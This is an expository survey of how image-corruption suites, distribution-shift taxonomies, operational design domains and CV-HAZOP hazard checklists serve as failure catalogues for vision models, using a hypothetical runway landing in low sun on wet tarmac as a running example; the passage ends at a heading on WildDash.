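# Lists of image corruptions and distribution shifts as failure catalogues for vision models

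## What the lists are and what they are asked to show

A failure catalogue is a list of the ways in which a system's inputs can go wrong. Engineers use it as evidence that they have tested the system against what it will meet. There are four main kinds for vision models, the programs that find or name objects in camera images. A corruption suite is a fixed set of software effects, such as noise, blur and simulated snow, that testers apply to ordinary photographs; ImageNet-C is the standard example. A hazard checklist is a table that experts fill in by going through a vision system part by part and asking what could go wrong at each; CV-HAZOP is an example. A taxonomy of distribution shift sorts unfamiliar images by what has changed in them. An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions, such as daylight or a minimum visibility, under which the makers of an automated system intend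 it to work.

People use all four lists to draw conclusions about conditions that nobody listed. For example, a detector that finds the runway in images from a camera on a landing aircraft might pass its developers' tests in simulated fog, blur and noise. Then one evening, an hour after rain, the aircraft approaches with the sun low ahead, and glare from the wet tarmac hides the white markings from the camera. What should the developers have concluded about this landing from the tests?

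*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested a small runway detector on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway, drew too loose a box around it or marked a runway where there was none. The error rate was 20% on the unaltered images. The study also applied five corruptions from ImageNet-C, each at three strengths. Fog raised the error rate only to between 24% and 29%. With added noise, the error rate was 32% at the lowest strength and 82% at the highest, so whether this model passes a noise test depends mostly on the strength the tester picks.

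The effect of fog can also depend on its severity, so a report that a detector was tested in fog means little unless it states how dense the fog was. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) added synthetic fog at ten densities to footage of small drones. The detector's accuracy score fell by 96% between clear sky and the thickest fog, with the steepest losses in light to moderate fog. Training on foggy images raised the score at every fog density but lowered it by 9.1% in clear sky, and the score still collapsed in extreme fog.

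None of the five runway corruptions looks much like sun on wet tarmac. The nearest is brightness, but it lightens the whole picture, whereas glare affects the part that holds the markings. A little direct evidence on low sun comes from March 2021, when the company Daedalean demonstrated a camera-based landing system on a light aircraft in Florida, with observers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, report that the sun was in the camera's view and caused severe glare on the first few approaches of an evening flight. The system still performed well on all three approaches to a runway absent from its training data. On the final landing, in light well outside its stated limits, it did not engage. Low sun alone therefore does not always defeat such a detector,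 but a few approaches with one camera are weak evidence about low sun combined with standing water.

### Failure lists for a simple sensor

Failure lists are much older than vision models. Reliability engineers developed failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) in the late 1950s to study malfunctions in military systems. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail (its failure modes) and works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. The FAA told manufacturers in *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), an advisory circular on aircraft systems, that a safety analysis must consider possible failure modes, including damage from external sources, and the probability of undetected failures.

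Once engineers have the list, they can do arithmetic with it. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German accident insurers, explains the method in a guide to safe machine controls. The analyst marks each failure mode as safe or dangerous, estimates how often it occurs and decides whether the system's built-in tests would detect it. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the rate of detected dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

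DC = Σλ_DD / (Σλ_DD + Σλ_DU)

Here λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect, and λ_DU is the rate of those they do not. The formula excludes safe failures, which at worst stop the machine. The guide classes coverage below 60% as "none", from 60% to 90% as "low", from 90% to 99% as "medium", and 99% or more as "high".

One example is the angle-of-attack vane, a small fin on the outside of an aircraft that turns with the airflow to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. *Augmented Imagefication* (2022), a paper on fault detection in air-data sensors, lists stuck vanes, constant offsets and extra noise among the faults to expect. The rates below are illustrative, and all four modes count as dangerous.

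| Failure mode | Failures per billion hours | Does a built-in test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vane sticks in one position | 50 | Yes: the reading stays flat while the aircraft pitches |
| Reading is off by a constant amount | 20 | No |
| Reading becomes very noisy | 20 | Yes: its spread exceeds a limit |
| Signal disappears | 10 | Yes: no reading arrives |

The tests detect 80 of the 100 failures, so coverage is 80%, or "low". If the engineers also compare the reading with a second vane's, they detect 15 of the 20 constant offsets, and coverage rises to 95%, or "medium".

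Now suppose they forgot that ice can freeze both vanes at the same wrong angle, so that the readings agree. This happens 25 times in a billion hours. The true coverage is then 95 out of 125, or 76%, and the system drops back to "low". They could not have found the error from the calculation, because the forgotten mode was missing from both the numerator and the denominator. IFA defines the denominator as "all conceivable dangerous failures", so the accuracy of the percentage depends on the analyst's ability to think of them.

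### Why images are harder

For a vane, that ability is fairly good. The output is one number, which can be wrong in only a few ways: it can freeze, shift, jitter, scale badly or vanish. The device has few parts, the physics is familiar, and maintenance records can show how often each failure occurs.

There are about 10^739,811 possible grey-scale pictures of 640 by 480 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. Nearly all of them are meaningless static. The main obstacle to testing is that nobody has a way to sort the meaningful ones into a manageable number of groups so that one test per group would be enough. Conditions can also interact. Low sun and wet tarmac may each be harmless alone but harmful together, and a list of only 20 conditions yields 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

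A vision model can fail without anything breaking. In the imaginary landing, the camera works perfectly and delivers an accurate picture of a dazzling scene, but one particular trained network handles that picture wrongly. Another network, trained on other images, might handle it correctly. Dario and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a given model is correct its "model scope". They concede that the notion is purely theoretical, since drawing the boundary would require the right answer for every possible image.

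Inspecting the software does not help much either. Aviation engineers normally check that their tests have exercised every part of a program's code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites a finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage of a neural network. The code is a short run of simple arithmetic. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and engineers cannot trace individual weights to individual functions.

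During the Florida flights, the landing system briefly tracked a river with two bridges while the aircraft was cruising between airports, because together they looked like a runway with its two ends. An analyst could add "river with two bridges" to a list afterwards, but it is hard to see how anyone would have thought to include it beforehand.

### Kinds of shift

Because individual failures are hard to foresee, researchers have tried to classify them more abstractly, by how the images a model is used on differ from the images it was trained on. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. If x is an image and y is its correct label, then p(x) describes how often each sort of image occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the image.

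In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a model may have trained on many clear pictures of an airfield but few foggy ones, yet the runway in a foggy picture is still a runway. If the fog is so thick that nobody could locate the runway from the picture, p(y|x) has changed too. A corruption in the strict sense must therefore leave its subject recognisable.

In a semantic shift, the image shows something that belongs to none of the classes the model knows. The mix of images p(x) changes here too, but p(y|x) now puts its weight on an answer that is not among the model's options. For example, Daedalean's system has a second network that measures the geometry of a runway from a small crop of the picture, and its designers count only crops that contain a runway as valid inputs. If the network receives a crop of a river, none of its possible outputs is correct.

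The boundary between covariate shift and semantic shift is less firm than the formulas make it look. Dario and colleagues also count new attributes of known classes as semantic shift. The imaginary landing is a covariate shift because a shiny wet runway is still a runway, but under their broader definition the shine could count as a new attribute and therefore as a semantic shift.

Researchers also distinguish shifts by how they obtain the images. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing images in software, such as by adding grey haze to a clear photograph. A natural shift consists of unaltered images taken under other conditions, such as on a foggy morning. Synthetic images are cheap and let the tester vary one thing at a time. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a cheap and reliable way to cover all conditions and environments,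 provided that developers mitigate the shift between synthetic and real pictures. This condition is important because software fog might mislead a model in ways that real fog does not, or the reverse.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if it is unlike the model's training data, regardless of how odd it looks to a person. Dario and colleagues trained their detector only on synthetic images, and they left real footage out of their test set to avoid the extra problem of adapting the model to it. An ordinary photograph of a runway on a fine day is therefore OOD for that detector. A model can still handle OOD inputs correctly, and it can fail on inputs that are not OOD. The same detector was correct on about three-quarters of the images in light fog and failed on a fifth of the images with no corruption.

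### Correlation

Much of the evidence on whether models' scores on listed shifts predict their scores on unlisted ones comes as a correlation coefficient, r. Researchers test several models on both kinds of shift, and r measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. An r of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line.

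The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. At r = 0.2 the share is 4%, and the prediction's typical error is only 2% smaller than that of always guessing the average. At r = 0.9 the share is 81%, and the typical error is 56% smaller.

If models' listed scores and their scores on the unlisted shift follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation r, someone who chooses the model with the better listed score from a pair also gets the better model on the unlisted shift with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This probability is 56% at r = 0.2, barely better than a coin toss, and 86% at r = 0.9.

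A high correlation (r) between models' error rates on listed and unlisted shifts does not show how large the errors on the unlisted shifts will be. If three models have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% on the listed shifts and 50%, 60% and 70% on an unlisted one, r is exactly 1, but every model's error rate is 40 percentage points higher on the unlisted shift.

### Ranking, level and completeness

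The developers of the runway detector could draw three different conclusions from their tests, and each needs its own evidence.

The ranking claim is that a model that does better than another on listed shifts will also do better on unlisted ones. This would justify using the list to choose between two candidate detectors. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) make a claim of this kind in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which introduced ImageNet-C. They present the benchmark as "showing which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications" and add that improvements on it should indicate general gains in robustness, because the corruptions are diverse and numerous. A high correlation between scores on listed and unlisted shifts across many models would support the ranking claim, even if every model did badly on the unlisted shifts.

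The level claim is that the error rate on listed shifts indicates the error rate on unlisted ones. Engineers need it to set an error budget, the share of a system's permitted failures allotted to one component. The runway results show that even the listed shifts have no single, settled error rate. Averaged over three strengths, the rate is 27% for fog and 58% for noise. The plain average over all 15 combinations of corruption and strength is 41%, but it would change if the testers dropped noise or added a second kind of fog. Engineers could weight the vane's failure modes by their rates of occurrence, but a corruption at a given strength comes with no such rate.

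The completeness claim is that the list leaves out no failure that matters. Anyone who approves a system because it passed everything on the list relies on this claim, at least tacitly. It is by far the most demanding of the three claims, because a single serious omission refutes it and no number of passed tests can establish it. It can also be false when the level claim is true. For example, a detector might err on one landing in a thousand, as its tests predicted, but make all of those errors on wet runways at sunset.

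The same risk applies to ODDs. Dario and colleagues limit theirs to clear daylight without adverse weather such as fog or rain, but do not mention water left on the ground after rain. Balduzzi and colleagues set firmer limits for the Florida system, requiring the sun to be more than 5° above the horizon, visibility of more than 4 km, and clearly visible markings. An approver could use the last condition to rule out the imaginary landing, but only if they recognised beforehand that sun on a wet surface can hide the markings.

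## How image-corruption and weather test suites are built and scored

### The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, such as "toucan" or "pelican". In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich used software to apply 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to ImageNet's validation photographs, which are held out from training. A classifier is therefore tested on 75 altered versions of each photograph.

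The table lists the corruptions in their four groups, with results for two networks. AlexNet, from 2012, is the suite's reference network, and its column shows the average error rate over the five severities. ResNet-50, from 2015, is still a common baseline, and its column shows its errors as a percentage of AlexNet's.

| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's error rate | ResNet-50 relative to AlexNet |
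|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 88.6% | 80% |
| Noise | Shot noise | Light arriving in discrete units | 89.4% | 82% |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 92.3% | 83% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A lens out of focus | 82.0% | 75% |
| Blur | Glass blur | A frosted window | 82.6% | 89% |
| Blur | Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | 78.6% | 78% |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards an object | 79.8% | 80% |
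| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7% | 78% |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7% | 75% |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 81.9% | 66% |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 56.5% | 57% |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting and the object's colour | 85.3% | 71% |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching of small regions | 64.6% | 85% |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | 71.8% | 77% |
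| Digital | JPEG | Lossy compression | 60.7% | 77% |

Fairly simple programs generate the weather effects. The fog program uses the diamond-square algorithm, which starts with random values at the corners of a grid and repeatedly fills in the points between them. Each new point takes the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and the offsets shrink as the grid gets finer. The program then adds the resulting cloudy texture, which is different for every image, to the photograph.

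Snow starts as random noise. The program enlarges the specks, deletes those below a threshold, smears the rest so that they look like falling flakes, and blends them into the picture. These steps come from the settings that *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) lists for a driving version of the effect. For frost, the ImageNet-C code overlays a random crop from a photograph of real frost. The snow, frost and fog effects all ignore what is in the scene, so the fog is no thicker over distant hills than over a dog in the foreground.

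Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does so to say it. A network trained on the suite's own fog could score well without handling unfamiliar corruptions any better. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Gaussian blur looks much like defocus blur, so tuning on one partly prepares a network for the other. The headline score doesn't penalise a network for failing when its lens is wet, because spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens, belongs to the tuning set. The score doesn't cover glare either, since glare is in neither set.

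### From error rates to a single score

To score a classifier f on a corruption c, testers add up its error rates E at the five severities s and divide by AlexNet's total. This is the corruption error (CE):

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. The division adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. For example, fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does.

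ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean photographs wrong. Its 15 corruption scores in the table average 76.9, while the published mCE is 76.7, because the table's entries are rounded. Each score is a percentage of AlexNet's error rate on the same corruption, not an error rate itself, so multiplying it by AlexNet's error rate gives ResNet-50's. For Gaussian noise, 80% of 88.6% is about 71%. Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's average error rate is about 61%.

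A second measure, the relative mCE, uses only the errors that the corruption adds. It is the average over the 15 corruptions of:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

Gaussian noise adds 47.0 percentage points to ResNet-50's error rate and 45.1 to AlexNet's, so ResNet-50's relative score is 104%. Over all corruptions it is 105.0%. On the same test results, ResNet-50 is much better than AlexNet by mCE but slightly worse by the relative score. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely changed between the two models, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better accuracy on ordinary images.

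The score also depends on which corruptions the designers chose to count separately. Suppose a developer halves ResNet-50's errors on noise without improving its performance on any other corruption. The three noise scores fall from 80, 82 and 83 to 40, 41 and 41.5, and mCE falls by 8.2 points to 68.5. This is about as large as the improvement from the smaller ResNet-18 (84.7) to ResNet-50. If the designers had treated the three kinds of noise as one entry, the drop would have been only 3.1 points. If they had averaged within each of the four groups first, it would have been 10.2 points.

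No grouping is obviously correct. The paper formally defines corruption robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by their approximate real-world frequencies, but mCE weights all 15 equally. Pixel noise therefore gets a fifth of the total weight, whether the images come from a phone in a dim room or a camera mounted on an aircraft at noon.

This weakens the argument that the suite's variety makes it a guide to general robustness. The variety does expose some narrow fixes. When the same researchers denoised the images before classifying them, mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because denoising also removed fine detail from noise-free images. But a fix that helps with noise and does no harm elsewhere would still look like a broad advance.

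Researchers still report mCE. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give scores of 66.5 for a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a network from 2022. Even at 53.6, ConvNeXt-base misclassifies roughly four in ten corrupted images, compared with 16% of clean ones. The paper also reports results on ImageNet-C-bar, a later suite with different corruptions.

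### Object detection and driving

A classifier only has to name the main object in a picture, whereas a car's vision system has to find many objects and say where each one is. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three standard detection datasets. They dropped the division by AlexNet. If P(c, s) is a detector's score on corruption c at severity s, then:

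Mean performance under corruption (mPC) = the average of P(c, s) over 15 corruptions and five severities

Relative performance under corruption (rPC) = mPC / P(clean)

Under the same corruptions, Faster R-CNN, a popular detector design, kept 60% of its clean performance on the fairly simple pictures of the Pascal VOC dataset, 50% on the more varied COCO dataset and 33% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. A detector's loss under a listed corruption therefore depends heavily on the original pictures, which makes it hard to apply an error rate from the suite to a new setting. Michaelis and colleagues accept that nobody can test every possible corruption. They offer a diverse set as a useful approximation and report that detectors with better scores on it also did better in natural bad weather.

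An average can hide one very bad result, so *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a comparison of 76 segmentation models (which label every pixel) and 61 object detectors, uses each model's result on its worst corruption at a given severity. This also makes it harder to raise a score by improving on several near-identical corruptions. For example, ResNet-50's highest error rate in ImageNet-C, averaged over severities, is 77%, on impulse noise. Halving its errors on all the noise corruptions would lower the worst error rate by only three points, to 74% on glass blur. However, a single harsh corruption can determine every model's score.

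Other researchers have tried to make the effects more realistic. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. Their fog follows the standard optical formula:

I = R·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

R is the pixel's colour without fog, A is the light from the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the thickness of the fog. The share of the object's own light that reaches the camera is t. When β is 0.02 per metre, the thickest setting in a foggy version of Cityscapes that Michaelis and colleagues also used, t is 67% for a car 20 metres away and 5% for one 150 metres away.

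ImageNet-C's fog does not obscure distant objects more than near ones, so the small rise in errors that Dario and colleagues found for their runway detector may understate the effect of real fog. Real fog would fade a distant runway much more than the fields in front of it.

Using distance in the same way improves other effects. In motion blur, nearby objects smear more than distant ones, and in the focus effects only part of the scene is sharp. Kar and colleagues also move the virtual camera so that one object partly hides another, and add lamps that cast shadows. For photographs without distance measurements, they estimate the distances with another neural network. For effects that have a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they set the severities so that the altered pictures differ from the originals by the same average amount in both suites.

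Cars usually carry several cameras and sometimes a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light. Xie and colleagues built the nuScenes-C suite to test models that combine these inputs into a map seen from above. It has eight corruptions, each at three severities. Six alter the images, "camera crash" cuts off two, four or five cameras, and "frame lost" drops frames at random. For models that use both cameras and lidar, Xie and colleagues also simulated a failed camera and a lidar that covers only the 90 degrees ahead.

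Two design choices limit what a good score can show. The suite uses severities chosen not to destroy performance entirely, so it leaves out the worst weather. For models that use both cameras and lidar, it corrupts the images but leaves the lidar data unchanged. Real fog and snow also scatter laser light, so a model that relies on lidar in the simulated fog may not be able to do so on the road.

### Photographed bad weather

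The alternative is to photograph real bad weather. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland for several days and selected 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 of night. They then drove the same routes in clear daylight and used GPS to match each image with a clear view of the same place.

Annotators first labelled whatever they could identify in the bad-weather image alone, then used the clear view and the surrounding video to fill in regions they had not been able to make out. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours for the whole set. Because of the second step, some of the correct labels refer to things that a person could not recognise in the bad-weather image, so ACDC goes beyond corruption in the strict sense. The dataset marks these regions, so testers can treat them separately.

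Sakaridis and colleagues deliberately kept the conditions separate. They recorded fog only by day and without rain or snow, and they kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. This makes it easier to tell which condition caused a failure, but it leaves out mixtures that drivers often meet, such as rain at night. A later test set, ACG, includes some of these mixtures. According to *BTSeg* (2023), a paper on adapting segmentation models to bad weather, ACG consists of 922 images selected from four existing datasets, including some of rain at night.

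| Suite | Makers | What varies | Some things left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C, COCO-C, Cityscapes-C | Michaelis and colleagues | The 15 effects of ImageNet-C | Rain, glare, drops on the lens, several effects at once |
| 3D Common Corruptions | Kar and colleagues | Fog, focus, camera motion, lighting, viewpoint, hidden objects, sensor noise, video compression | Rain, snow, wet ground, drops on the lens |
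| nuScenes-C | Xie and colleagues | Brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, colour depth, missing cameras and frames | Rain, glare, drops on the lens, fog that affects camera and lidar together |
| ACDC | Sakaridis and colleagues | Real fog, night, rain and snow | Low sun, mixtures of conditions |

None of the four would have tested the imaginary landing into a low sun on a wet runway. ACDC probably comes closest because its rain images show real wet roads, though not in sunlight.

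### Suites for vision-language models

The newest suites have longer lists and test vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses 49 kinds of alteration, 42 of them at three severities, for 133 settings in total. It keeps most of ImageNet-C's effects and adds rain, rotation, perspective changes, blocked-out regions, watermarks, overlaid text and mirror images. Its scored effects include spatter, which ImageNet-C reserved for tuning.

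The main comparison covers nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the largest commercial models. On MMBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about everyday pictures, the nine models answered between 85% and 91% correctly on clean images. Most mild corruptions lowered accuracy by a percentage point or less, but every model had at least one setting that lowered it by 26 to 34 points. The worst was usually upsampling, a resizing step that fills in new pixels by interpolation, or a strong elastic distortion.

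The severity labels were a poor guide to difficulty. Glass blur at its lowest setting lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while drastically darkening the picture lowered them by 1.6. Saxena and colleagues suggest this is because most of these models cut a picture into small patches, and distortions that move pixels around disturb the patches more than a change of brightness does. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 graded effects did at full strength. Some of that drop may come from the answer key, which stayed the same even though flipping a picture can change the right answer to a question about what is above or below something else.

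Saxena and colleagues also calculated an mCE, but on MMBench they divided by the errors of Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google, so the best score of 62.9 cannot be compared with any score on ImageNet-C. The ranking also changed with the questions. InternVL3.5-14B came seventh of nine on MMBench and first on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, exam-style questions, even though the corruptions were identical. Because the order of the models can change this much under the same corruptions, a tester has less reason to expect it to hold under different ones.

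On MMMU-Pro, one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored about half a percentage point higher on average with corrupted images than with clean ones, a difference of fewer than three questions out of 532. The model scored only seven points lower with no image at all, so corrupting the images could not do much harm in most cases.

*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains. It tested models on several question sets after adding noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog to the pictures. On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about figures, fog raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6 from 26.5% to 30.7%, and noise raised it to 29.8%. On questions that require reading text in a photograph, defocus blur lowered the same model's accuracy from 63.8% to 51.5%. A newer model, Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, scored 61.6% on MathVista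 with clean images, and no degradation raised its score on any of the question sets. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), a model's accuracy on questions about photographs rose from 56.8% to 58.6% and then 60.5% as overexposure became more severe, another sign that the severity labels do not rank pictures by difficulty for a model.

Damaging a picture can sometimes help a model. Xing and colleagues found that one of the older models concentrated its attention on fewer regions of a degraded picture, and they suggest that this helped it focus on the relevant ones. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, give a less flattering explanation. They tested 13 models on 849 questions with 19 corruptions, applied one at a time, and every model lost accuracy on average, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. These figures exaggerate the effect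 on ordinary questions, because the researchers picked questions on which corruption tended to change the answers of three small models.

Those averages don't show that answers changed in both directions. Corruption turned 23% of the right answers wrong and 10% of the wrong answers right. Sui and colleagues interpret most of the corrections as instability, because they were more common at the severities where the most right answers became wrong.

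These two rates can be used to estimate roughly when corruption will raise a model's accuracy. A model that is wrong most of the time has few right answers to lose and many wrong ones that might become right by luck. If the rates were the same for every model, which they surely are not, corruption would raise the accuracy of any model that started below about 30%. Both of the older models that gained on MathVista started below that, at 23.3% and 26.5%, and the newer one that lost started far above it. But low starting accuracy can't explain every gain, because LLaVA-1.6 also gained an average of 0.35 points on a set of school science questions, where it started at 71%.

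## Hazard checklists for computer vision

A hazard checklist starts from the process that produces an image, so it can include hazards that nobody yet knows how to simulate. A corruption suite contains only effects that its makers can program or photograph. The checklist method comes from the chemical industry, where engineers carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) on a plant. They take each part in turn, list the quantities that describe it, such as the flow in a pipe, and combine each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". Experts then work out what "no flow" or "reverse flow" would mean in practice and what harm could follow.

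In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They preferred it to FMEA because analysts can use it with little prior knowledge of the system and because its guide words prompt ideas.

### From the light source to the algorithm

Zendel and colleagues describe vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air and strikes one or more objects before it reaches the camera. The camera turns the light into digital data, from which an algorithm extracts an answer. A hazard is anything that causes a loss of information along the way, and analysts record it where the loss first occurs. They therefore record fog under the medium, even if its effects only become obvious in the algorithm's output.

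The team divided this chain into seven locations and gave each a set of parameters. The medium's parameters, for example, are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. Of the 17 guide words, seven are standard in every HAZOP. The team added five about space, such as "close/remote", and five about time, such as "faster/slower".

The 52 parameters and the guide words form 884 combinations. Several contributors worked through these separately, with at least three of the paper's authors covering each location, and then compared their results. They kept a combination if any one of them could give it a sensible meaning. Some combinations had no such meaning and others had several, and after a year the team had 947 meaningful entries.

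The table shows one simplified entry for each location. The entries come from a longer version of the study, reprinted in Zendel's doctoral thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), which collects the main papers on the method.

| Location | Parameter | Guide word | What the experts took it to mean | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Intensity | More | The source is brighter than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
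| Medium | Particles | Faster | Particles move faster than expected | Blurred particles hide the scene |
| Object | Texture | No | The object has no texture | Nothing on its surface can be matched between two views |
| Objects | Reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Camera optics and mechanics | Aperture | Where else | Reflections between lenses project the aperture's outline | The algorithm takes the ghost image for an object |
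| Camera electronics | Exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details are lost in the dark |
| Algorithm | Models | Part of | The algorithm's models are incomplete | It misses or misidentifies things |

### Two entries worked through

One entry combines an object's reflectance with the guide word "as well as", which stands for something extra. The experts took this to mean an object with both shiny and dull surfaces, such as the wet runway in the imaginary landing. The dull parts scatter light evenly, but the shiny parts produce a bright highlight, and the glare can interfere with recognition.

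The checklist therefore covers a case that the corruption suites miss, but the entry mentions neither water nor the sun. The developers of a runway detector would have to turn the entry into a test image themselves, and they might satisfy it with a picture of a shiny hangar roof beside a dry runway.

The other entry combines the positions of objects with "spatial periodic", meaning a regular pattern in space. The experts thought of similar objects standing at even intervals, which an algorithm might confuse with one another. This matters in stereo vision, which measures distance by comparing the pictures from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one does:

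Z = f·B / d

In the equation Z = fB/d, Z is the distance to the object, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels, known as the disparity. Suppose f is 700 pixels, B is half a metre and a fence post stands 10 metres away. The post should shift by 35 pixels. If an identical post appears 15 pixels further along, the algorithm may match the wrong one, even when both pictures are sharp. It then measures a shift of 50 pixels and puts the post at 7 metres.

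### Testing the list on stereo vision

Testers can use the list to find gaps in existing test images and to predict where algorithms will struggle. Zendel and colleagues tried both on stereo vision. Six experts sorted the 947 entries and judged 289 relevant to the task. They set aside 552 as not applicable and 106 because nobody could check them by looking at the images alone.

The experts then searched three popular datasets for at least one example of each relevant hazard. They found 34 of the 289 (12%) in the 2006 edition of Middlebury, a set of indoor scenes, and 57 (20%) in the 2014 edition. KITTI, a larger set of street scenes, contained 76 (26%), including motion blur and reflections on the windscreen. Most of the hazards they found involved overexposure, underexposure, a lack of texture or one object hiding another. Many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources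 acting together were missing from all three datasets.

These percentages resemble the diagnostic coverage of the angle-of-attack vane but are cruder, because common and rare hazards count equally and one image is enough for a hazard to count as covered.

To test whether the hazards caused errors, the researchers outlined them in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. They counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than two pixels. In the longer version of the study that Zendel reprints, every algorithm had a higher error rate inside the outlines than over whole images on every dataset. The ratio of the two rates ranged from 1.07 to 2.31 and averaged about 1.6.

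As a control, the researchers placed boxes of the same size at random in the same images. Error rates in these boxes did not differ significantly from those for whole images, so the size of the regions was not the cause. The effect was clearer for some algorithms than for others, and for one of the more complex ones it was not statistically significant. On KITTI, the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances often failed on the hazards too, because it has trouble with reflections, glass and very dark materials. The correct distance was available for only 37% of the pixels inside the outlines, so the KITTI ratios could be very inaccurate.

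This is good evidence that the experts marked difficult regions, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete. To test completeness, the researchers would have had to start from the regions where the algorithms failed and check whether each failure had an entry. The ratios would still have been above 1 even if many pixels had gone wrong for unlisted reasons.

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, repeated the exercise with a shorter, more precise list. Analysts had read the same generic entry in considerably different ways, so the team agreed on one description per hazard and merged duplicates, leaving 117 hazards for stereo vision. They looked for these hazards in the Middlebury and KITTI datasets, another set of road scenes and two sets of computer-generated images. They found 48 across the five datasets, and 50 were in none of them. The remaining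 19 were presumably ones the analysts disputed or could not score.

The missing hazards included dried mud on one lens, a crack across the lens, and a highly transparent object that distorts another object inside it. A developer could photograph most of these fairly easily, and such lists are probably the method's most practical product.

The coverage figures are less stable. KITTI covered 26% of the relevant hazards in the first study but only 14 of 117, or 12%, in the second, even though the second study also included a newer edition of the dataset. For the second study, the analysts had merged many entries and required each hazard to fill a reasonable part of the image. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the list of hazards and the rules for counting them.

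The abstract of the 2017 paper mentions nine algorithms, but the text names only eight, one of them a neural network. For each algorithm, the researchers sorted the images by the share of pixels whose disparity was off by more than four pixels. Across the datasets and algorithms, images tagged with a hazard were over-represented among those with at least a fifth of their pixels wrong and under-represented among those with fewer than a tenth wrong. On one of the computer-generated sets, 13 hazard images separated the algorithms about as well as 13 random ones, but each hazard image also came with a possible reason for the failure.

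Outlining hazards by hand takes a lot of work. *UnrealStereo* (2016) describes a tool that avoids this work by building scenes in a virtual world, where the tester controls each hazard and the software marks the affected regions automatically.

### WildDash

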